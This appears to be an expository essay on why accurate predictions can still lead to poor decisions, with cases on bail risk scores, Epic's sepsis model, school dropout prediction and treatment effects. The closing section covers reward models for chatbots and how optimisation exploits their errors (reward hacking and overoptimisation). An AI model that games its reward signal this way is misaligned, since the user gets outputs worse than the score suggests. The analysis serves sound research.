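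Researchers have two main ways to correct for the missing outcomes. If the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, they can estimate how the model would do on the full group. This method fails in the example above because the judge noticed things that aren't in the records. The other way is to find something that affected who was released but not how people behaved. Kleinberg's team used the chance assignment of cases to lenient or strict judges in New York, but many courts and lenders have nothing similar.

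### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Accuracy can also change when a model is used in a new place. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that updates each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

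In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using. Across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals, its AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

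The prediction target changed along with the hospital, so the drop shouldn't be attributed to the change of hospital alone. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic's model was therefore predicting which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognize, and when. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

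A later study of nine hospitals in one network gives cleaner evidence about the effect of patient population. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model's AUC in that study ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

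Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had made this adjustment (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, and it beat the first version at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

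Even the new figures depend on how researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted second version at three Boston-area hospitals. When they judged each hospitalization by its highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged the scores hour by hour, which is closer to what a doctor experiences. The hourly method also involves arbitrary choices, such as how far ahead to look, so neither figure is simply the correct one.

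A sepsis model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that the performance of another hospital-trained model varied substantially across three common definitions and was best on one called Sepsis-3. Epic used Sepsis-3 to develop the second version of its model, and both 2026 tests of that version also used it. Part of the second version's lead over the first may therefore come from being tested on the definition used to develop it.

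Risk scores for defendants also work poorly in places unlike those they were built on. Wang and colleagues note that developers built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from 1.5 million cases in about 300 US jurisdictions, but some places using it have a violent reoffending rate less than a tenth of the rate in those data. A threshold that makes sense for the original data will flag far too many people in those places.

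### A framework for checking validity

Coston and colleagues hold that a predictive model used in high-stakes decisions must at least be valid, fit the values of the people it affects, and be reliable, meaning that its results stay consistent over time and across conditions. They put validity first because other checks depend on it. For example, auditors checking the health-cost model for fairness would have found no problem if they had compared its scores only with costs.

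They sort threats to validity by what is out of line:

- **The inputs** may have no plausible connection to the outcome, as when someone tries to predict criminality from faces.
- **The target** may differ from what the decision-maker wants to know.
- **The population** in the data may differ from the people the model will score.

To find such problems before anyone builds a model, they suggest asking its future users what they would ask an oracle who knew the future. A child welfare agency might ask, "Will this child suffer harm or neglect in the next year?" The agency then compares that question with the outcomes in its records. One outcome it could predict is whether someone reports the family again. The agency can see this for every family, but people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the actual risk to the child. Another is removal from home, which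 the agency sees only for families it investigates. If the agency predicts removal to avoid the bias in reports, it has to accept selective labels, and an accuracy figure for either model would not reveal this trade-off.

Coston and colleagues accept that some mismatch is unavoidable, if only because a model's data come from the past. The size of the mismatch matters most, but their questions set no limit on it. The questions do include whether a model is appropriate at all, whereas people who write release checklists tend to assume that the model will be deployed once every box is ticked.

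### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues go further and put the burden of proof on developers. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and making decisions about those people based on the predictions. For example, a college does this if it admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades. Setting a minimum test score doesn't count, and neither does training a model to imitate admissions officers, because that model doesn't predict a future outcome.

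They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight that were widely used and had serious consequences. The eight include COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and Optum's ImpactPro, the model that Obermeyer's team examined. Others predict job performance, loan repayment and suicide risk. Wang and colleagues looked for seven flaws in each:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
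- The target differs from what the decision-maker cares about.
- The training data differ from the cases the model meets in use.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict, with or without machine learning.
- Error rates differ between groups in ways that technical changes cannot fully remove.
- A proper appeals process uses up much of the time and money that automation saves.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

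"Against Predictive Optimization" reports at least some evidence of all seven flaws in each of the eight systems it examines. It grades the evidence as concrete for 22 of the 56 combinations and partial or circumstantial for the other 34, including all seven for a life insurance model. It attributes many of the gaps to secrecy and a lack of research. The paper argues that people should expect the same flaws in new systems because they come from the ordinary steps of building such a model. It therefore recommends that developers have to answer 27 questions about the flaws before deployment. Until now, civil society has had to prove harm in one system after another.

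The presumption is weaker when less is at stake. Wang and colleagues have little objection to a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements. They also allow that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm.

### Are these only the faults of bad models?

Defenders of prediction can reply that a better model would fix many of these flaws. The health-cost case supports them, because changing the target removed most of the measured bias while the data and training method stayed the same. Epic's second version is also clearly better than its first. Both improvements count against the claim that the flaws are built into the approach. But the repair to the health-cost model depended on a good independent measure of illness, and courts have no such measure of crime to use in place of rearrest.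 They are better placed to predict missed hearings, which they record themselves.

Defenders can also reply that people have the same faults. A judge never finds out what the people she jailed would have done, and clinicians miss sepsis. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased. In Obermeyer's study, doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias.

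This second reply is a good answer to a presumption that applies only to machines. Wang and colleagues show that the flaws are common in prominent systems, but not that those systems do worse than what came before.

Neither reply shows that accuracy justifies a system's decisions. A developer who says "people are worse" has to show that people are worse at predicting the outcome that matters, among those the decisions will affect. Comparing judges with a model on rearrests among released defendants doesn't show this, because rearrest may not be the outcome that matters and the comparison leaves out defendants who were detained. The model's own accuracy figure has the same two gaps. A model's mistakes can also affect more patients than one doctor's, because hundreds of hospitals may use the same prediction target.

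Wang and colleagues' presumption is too one-sided, but they are right that developers and the institutions that buy from them should do the checking. Those organizations hold the data, and outsiders often cannot get it. The manufacturer of the health-cost model had millions of patient records it could have used to compare the model's scores with illness, but it learned of the problem from outside researchers.

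## From a prediction to an action

A correct probability isn't enough to decide what to do. A 50% chance of rain is a good enough reason to carry an umbrella but not to call off a wedding, though the forecast is equally accurate for both. *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) divides an algorithmic decision into two steps. A predictive model turns facts about a person into a probability, and a decision function turns that probability into an action. The second step needs a scale of how good or bad each possible result would be, which outcome records don't contain. Beigang adds that calling a decision "accurate" is a category mistake, because only predictions can match or fail to match the facts.

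### The threshold rule

The simplest decision function is a threshold, which depends on the costs of two mistakes. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a false positive, meaning someone who would not have had the outcome. Let C_FN be the cost of failing to act on someone who does have it. Right choices count as costing nothing. If the outcome has probability p, then:

- Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
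- Not acting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN.

Acting is better when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP. Solving for p gives the rule:

act when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrong release is four times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold for detention is 1/5, or 0.2. If a needless detention is four times as bad as a wrong release, the threshold is 0.8. Two judges who hold these different values can agree completely about a defendant's risk, but if his score is 0.5, the first should detain him and the second should release him. Better data might change his score, but the judges could not use it to determine whose values are right.

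The rule can also be applied in reverse, to infer from a threshold how the two mistakes are being weighed. A court that detains everyone whose predicted risk is above 30% is treating a wrong release as 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention, even if nobody there has thought about it. A threshold of 50% treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which is hard to defend in decisions about jail or cancer.

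Thresholds are often not based on a comparison of errors. In the working paper *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note that an organisation may set the threshold by how many people it can afford to help. They add that many places use a published table to convert PSA scores into recommendations, and that it is unclear how the table's thresholds were chosen.

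### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a more general argument of this kind in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He concluded that scientists can't do their job without making value judgments about the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, which philosophers call "inductive risk".

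The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. A numerical risk score seems to fit this description, since the developer supplies the probability and the court chooses the threshold for acting on it. But Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability of 0.5 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5, and someone has to decide when the data are good enough to accept it. Jeffrey's division of labour also fails when a tool gives its users a label such as "high risk" instead of a number, because the developer has already chosen the threshold.

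Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that developers should not adjust predictions to bring about good results, even if values are unavoidable. They imagine policymakers who disagree about which unemployed people should get scarce places on training courses. "Hawks" want to give the places to people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, and "doves" to people at the highest risk. A prediction that already favours the doves' policy can't help the two sides settle their disagreement. It is better to keep judgments about how bad each kind of error is in the threshold, where people can see them and argue about them.

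### Risk and the effect of acting

The threshold rule makes the large assumption that acting on a true case puts things right. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, use two decisions about rain to explain when this matters. Someone who sees clouds needs to know whether it will rain to decide whether to take an umbrella, while a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

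They express the difference in one equation. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The value of doing slightly more of the action is:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the action. An umbrella's direct value depends on whether it rains, so calculating it requires a prediction. The second term is how much the outcome matters multiplied by how much the action changes it, which requires knowledge of cause and effect. The second term is zero for an umbrella because it has no effect on the rain, and the first is zero for a rain dance because it has no direct value.

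Most medical treatments are meant to change the outcome. Suppose two patients are at risk of a heart attack, and a treatment helps one of them much more than the other:

| | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Patient B | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

A perfect model of untreated heart attack risk ranks A, at 60%, above B, at 20%. If a clinic has 100 patients like A, 100 like B and enough of the treatment for 100 people, treating the patients like A prevents two heart attacks and treating those like B prevents 15. A more accurate risk model would not help, because both risk figures are already correct.

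The threshold rule needs a correction to handle this. If c is how bad the treatment is, L is how bad a heart attack is, and r₀ and r₁ are the risks without and with treatment, then the clinic should treat when (r₀ − r₁) × L > c. Suppose a heart attack is 20 times as bad as the treatment. The expected benefit of treatment, (r₀ − r₁) × L, is then 3c for B but only 0.4c for A, so the clinic should treat B and not A, even if it has enough for both. The original rule is the special case in which treatment removes the whole risk. Under that rule, the threshold would be 5% and the clinic would treat both patients.

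Some people would still put A first because A is worse off. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good moral reasons to prioritize the people at greatest risk, but they want decision-makers to defend that choice openly instead of presenting it as efficient. Putting those people first is also less attractive when the treatment barely helps them.

People at higher risk may or may not benefit more from help. Liu and colleagues describe a US programme that gave people on unemployment benefits a score from 1 to 20 for how long they would probably need them, and required those with high scores to attend job services. A 2003 study by Black and colleagues found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In Swiss records, by contrast, Zezulka and Genin found that training tended to help high-risk workers more. Policymakers there who wanted to prioritise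 the worst-off could do so without raising long-term unemployment overall, so those focused on the overall rate had little reason to object. A model's accuracy at predicting unemployment would not distinguish the Swiss case from the American one.

### How common are umbrella problems?

Kleinberg's team thinks that problems like the umbrella decision are common and important. Their main example is hip or knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who will die soon after it. They studied 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, who had this surgery in 2010. About 1.4% died within a month of surgery, and another 4.2% later in the first year.

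The team trained a model on two-thirds of the patients, using 3,305 facts from their insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Of the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died between one and twelve months after surgery. The team then simulated giving those operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk. Across Medicare, the change would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people more likely to benefit. It would also delay surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year.

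Surgery itself can kill patients, so the team left out deaths in the first month to keep the question close to pure prediction. They also considered whether the highest-risk patients might have the most to gain, perhaps because they were in the most pain. But physical therapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

Wang and colleagues reply that few real problems are like the umbrella example, and that they have found none in which causal modelling is unnecessary for choosing the best intervention. The surgery example gives them some support. The mortality forecast was useful only because the researchers had separate reasons, based on indirect signs of pain, to think that the benefit of surgery did not rise with risk. But the researchers could check that assumption at least roughly, and a decision-maker who has done so is in a much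 better position than one who has only an AUC.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another program in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

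The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below average. A hospital that treated them as outpatients because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that kept the risk low.

The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they were more worried about similar patterns in the networks that they had no way to find.

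Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data with a newer type of readable model. They had records of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. On the 4,352 patients they kept for testing, the new model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the four other methods they tried. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original team had not noticed the last two patterns, which Caruana and colleagues suspect also come from faster or more aggressive care.

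Testing a model's accuracy can't reveal this problem, because the patients in the test set received the same care as those in the training set. Removing the asthma term would probably make the model look slightly less accurate on the test while making it safer to use.

In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the uncorrected model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how asthmatic patients will do with the care they normally get, while a doctor who is thinking of sending one home wants to know how that patient will do without it. Liu and colleagues find that most tools make the insurer's kind of prediction, because developers train them on past records without accounting for who received help.

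### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

A model can also identify the right people without helping them much. Since 2012 Wisconsin has given schools a prediction of whether each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. The system uses more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools to label each pupil low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders against what happened later.

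The predictions were informative, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. The scores were badly calibrated because they underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, but they ranked pupils in roughly the right order.

The state turns a continuous risk score into a label at a fixed cutoff. To find out whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cutoff. These pupils are nearly identical, except that the state tells schools to give priority to one group, so a difference in their graduation rates is probably an effect of the label. Among 1,888 pupils near the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of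 2 points to a rise of 11.6.

This result does not show that the system failed. A rise of 5 points would be a large benefit, and the study can't rule out a rise twice as large. It also provides little evidence about pupils far from the cutoff. But after almost a decade of fairly accurate predictions, nobody could say with confidence that the predictions had helped pupils graduate. One possible reason is that schools lacked the money or guidance to do much for the pupils the system flagged.

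Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the available facts and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils each model scored worst, 61% graduated in the first model's group and 68% in the second's, so the full model was better at finding future dropouts. But if help raises the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates.

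That argument depends on the help working equally well in both groups, which the study could test only roughly. A system based on schools would also overlook struggling pupils in good districts, but it would make it possible to fund smaller classes and better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

Predictions can be more useful when they are paired with effective help. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

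### Forecasts that change what they predict

Wisconsin wants pupils it predicts are at high risk of not graduating to get help and graduate, which would make the predictions wrong. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for cases in which making or acting on a prediction changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions. If an app predicts that a road will be busy, drivers may avoid it, making the prediction false. If a credit score leads a bank to think a borrower is risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

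*Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. Later economists proved that a forecaster can account for the forecast's influence and still be right, as long as outcomes respond to the forecast without sudden jumps.

A forecast that comes true may still be a bad one to act on. In an extreme case, every borrower's risk of default would become whatever the bank predicts. A forecast of 20% for everyone would then be perfectly calibrated, and so would a forecast of 5%. Borrowers would be much better off with the 5% forecast, but calibration gives the bank no reason to prefer it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts can shape outcomes and match them perfectly while explaining none of the differences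 between people.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how this could harm patients. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to keep it for patients with the best chance of surviving six months. Researchers build a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

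Some made-up numbers show what happens next:

1. While everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. The model learns these figures correctly.
2. The hospital stops treating the patients with fast-growing tumours, and their survival falls to 20%.
3. The other patients still get radiotherapy, which does nothing for them, and their survival stays at 70%.
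4. If the two groups are the same size, the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

The hospital has withdrawn treatment from exactly the patients whom the treatment helped, and the model now looks better at telling survivors from non-survivors. The paper proves that this can happen whenever a hospital that used to treat everyone begins to withhold an effective treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. It uses no patient data, and its proofs cover only a simple setting with one yes-or-no fact about each patient. In simulations of that setting, such harmful models appeared even with ordinary treatment effects.

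A calibration check would catch the problem in this example, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But calibration also worsens when a model helps patients. If doctors give an effective treatment to patients whom a model considers likely to die, fewer of them die than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has changed no group's outcomes. A hospital that withdrew every model whose accuracy fell could therefore withdraw the ones that save lives. The researchers recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it.

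### Profiling and total crime

Forecasts can also affect people they don't flag. In *Against Prediction* (2006), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that when police focus on a group that does have a higher crime rate, total crime may rise, because people who know the police are watching someone else have less reason to obey the law.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 members, and the police search both equally. In the first group 100 people commit crimes, and in the second 50 do. The police then move most of their searches to the first group. The number of offenders there falls only slightly, to 95, because its members have few other ways to earn money. In the second group, where people respond more strongly to the risk of being caught, the number rises to 70. The total rises from 150 to 165, even though the first group still has more offenders, as the police predicted.

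Harcourt's conclusion holds only if the profiled group responds less to changes in policing than the other group does, which he thought plausible where the profiled group has fewer legal opportunities. If it responds more, the same policy reduces crime. Crime rates alone can't settle which group responds more, because they measure how often people offend, not how they would react to a change in policing. The argument is therefore weak as a general prediction about profiling, but much better as an objection to police who cite an accurate profile as proof that using it will reduce crime.

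### When a prediction is enough

One remedy for many of these problems is to predict what would happen under each available option. Doctors would then see a pneumonia patient's risk in hospital and at home, and could weigh the drawbacks of each option themselves. Zezulka and Genin favour such predictions partly because hawks and doves could both use them. But they are harder to produce. Liu and colleagues explain that the records must include similar people who received each option and contain whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome. If hospitals have sent almost every asthmatic patient to intensive care, no method can reliably learn from their records how such patients would do at home.

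Sometimes a decision-maker needs only an ordinary prediction and a view of the costs. This is true when the action has no effect on the predicted outcome and its value depends only on that outcome, as with taking an umbrella when rain is forecast. It is also true when people at higher risk reliably benefit more from the action. A drug that cuts everyone's risk by a quarter takes one patient from 40% to 30% and another from 8% to 6%, so treating the patients at highest risk first prevents the most harm. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Los Angeles programme that predicts who will become homeless and offers them a substantial amount of money. If the money nearly always prevents homelessness, it hardly matters that it works better for some people than for others.

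Detention prevents almost all missed hearings and crimes outside jail while it lasts, so a defendant's risk if released is a fair measure of what detention would prevent. This is one reason prediction was so useful in the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, although they say the gains depend on specifying the payoffs.

The same score is much weaker support for supervised release, which can range from electronic tagging to counselling. Cook County, Illinois, for a time used PSA scores to recommend it. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision there reduced missed hearings somewhat more for higher-risk defendants, but that the effect was also larger on average for white defendants than for Black and Hispanic ones. Even if every score is correct, a risk threshold could therefore put many people under surveillance who benefit little from it.

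## Reward models: accurate on comparisons, unreliable under optimisation

Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed sample of answers. Training then changes the chatbot's answers to get higher scores from the reward model, and the highest-scoring answers can include the ones the reward model gets most wrong. A court's risk score, by contrast, is applied to the defendants police bring in, who can't change their age or past convictions to lower it.

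### From comparisons to scores

Raters read a prompt and two answers and choose the better one. The reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, gives each answer a score r. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard formula for connecting the scores to the choices, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

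The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A is 2 points ahead. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which is 0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points ahead and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. RewardBench 2 is a harder test. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, and guessing would be right on a quarter of those. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues tested scored 84.1%.

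Developers can then use the reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, which can change its behaviour a great deal.

### A rare flaw and a long search

Suppose that 1 in 200 of a chatbot's answers cites an invented source, and that a reward model scores every one of these above every sound answer but otherwise ranks answers perfectly. If developers test it on random pairs of answers, about 1% will contain one flawed answer and one sound one (2 × 0.005 × 0.995). The reward model gets all of those pairs wrong and still has an accuracy of about 99%.

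Best-of-n picks a flawed answer whenever at least one of the n answers is flawed, which has a probability of 1 − 0.995^n:

| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking a flawed one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 400 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A second reward model with the same 99% accuracy might make all its mistakes when comparing answers of nearly equal quality. The answer it chose from 400 would then be almost as good as the best one.

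Higher accuracy protects against a search of a given size, but a larger search can undo that protection. If only 1 in 20,000 answers had the flaw, accuracy would be 99.99% and best-of-400 would pick a flawed answer 2% of the time, but best-of-40,000 would bring the figure back to 87%. Lukas Fluri and colleagues make the general point in the subtitle of their 2024 paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which says that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the gap in true quality between the result of training and the best result it could have reached.

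Guaranteeing that the top-scored answer is close to the best one available would require a limit on the reward model's largest error, not its average error. If every score is within 0.1 of the answer's true quality, the top-scored answer is at most 0.2 worse than the best one, because the model may have overrated the former by 0.1 and underrated the latter by 0.1. But testing a sample of answers can't establish such a limit for every answer a chatbot might write.

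### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to chart this effect carefully for reward models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores while tracking the large model's score.

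The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far optimisation has moved the probabilities of different answers from where they started. For best-of-n, true quality followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed d(α − β log d). Here α stands for the early gain and β for how quickly errors eat into it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

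The mildest form of Goodhart's law, in which each score is the true quality plus unrelated random noise, does not explain this decline. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, the reward model would order 75% of pairs correctly, and true quality would keep rising half as fast as the score. Developers could then predict the real gain from the model's accuracy. Since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, at least some of the errors must have been of another kind, such as errors concentrated among the top-scoring answers.

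*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares the mild version's predictions with its own best-of-n results. In some experiments true quality hardly fell however hard the researchers optimised, but in others it clearly dropped, even though the reward models had similar accuracy.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Some methods train the chatbot directly on the raters' comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports much the same pattern across training methods and model sizes.

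### The right order at the wrong distance

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this affects how quickly a chatbot learns. Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both are perfectly accurate on this pair. But reinforcement learning increases an answer's probability more when its score is further above the average, so the chatbot learns much more slowly from the second model.

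Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of the chatbot's likely answers and their mean. It is 0.16 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second. They prove that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse of the variance's cube root, which makes the minimum time about 12 times as long with the second model. Multiplying all the scores by a constant may not help, because answers the chatbot almost never gives may already take up the rest of the scale.

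The proof covers any language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it assumes tiny training steps and exact calculations of which way to adjust the model. A stronger result also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. Under these assumptions, for any starting chatbot, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while an almost completely inaccurate one can produce it quickly. The inaccurate one does this by scoring a single good answer much higher than everything else, even though it gets nearly all the other comparisons wrong.

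Razin and colleagues find that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well and others don't, so they don't conclude that accurate reward models are bad. Which ones work also depends on the chatbot, since the same reward model can give widely different scores to one chatbot's likely answers and similar scores to another's.

The researchers tested this on Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using a separate reward model to supply the true scores. They compressed those scores without changing their order, which made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. It improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate reward models did, including some that ranked only about two-thirds of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true scores. With longer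 training, imperfect models' gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. A developer may therefore have good reason to choose a less accurate reward model for a short training run, but accuracy matters more for a long one.

A reward model's mistakes can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers a chatbot that often gives a mediocre answer and very rarely an excellent one. Training on correct scores can leave it stuck giving the mediocre answer nearly all the time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this. The paper also proves, for a simplified chatbot with a single prompt, that mistakes about sufficiently rare answers hardly affect reinforcement learning. A very rare flaw that best-of-n would find in a large enough sample may thus do no harm in a short training run. But for this guarantee to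 hold, the flaw has to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer.

### How well benchmark scores predict results

The link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of optimising against it depends on the optimisation method. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same language model, each on data in which they had flipped a different share of the labels. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it. The correlation between a substitute's accuracy and the share of the possible improvement it delivered was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Even so, substitutes with similar accuracy could give quite different results.

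Malik and colleagues found a closer link for best-of-n. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question in tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated with the test results at 0.87. With only 16 answers per question, however, a flaw that occurs in 1 in 200 answers would appear in only about 8% of the sets.

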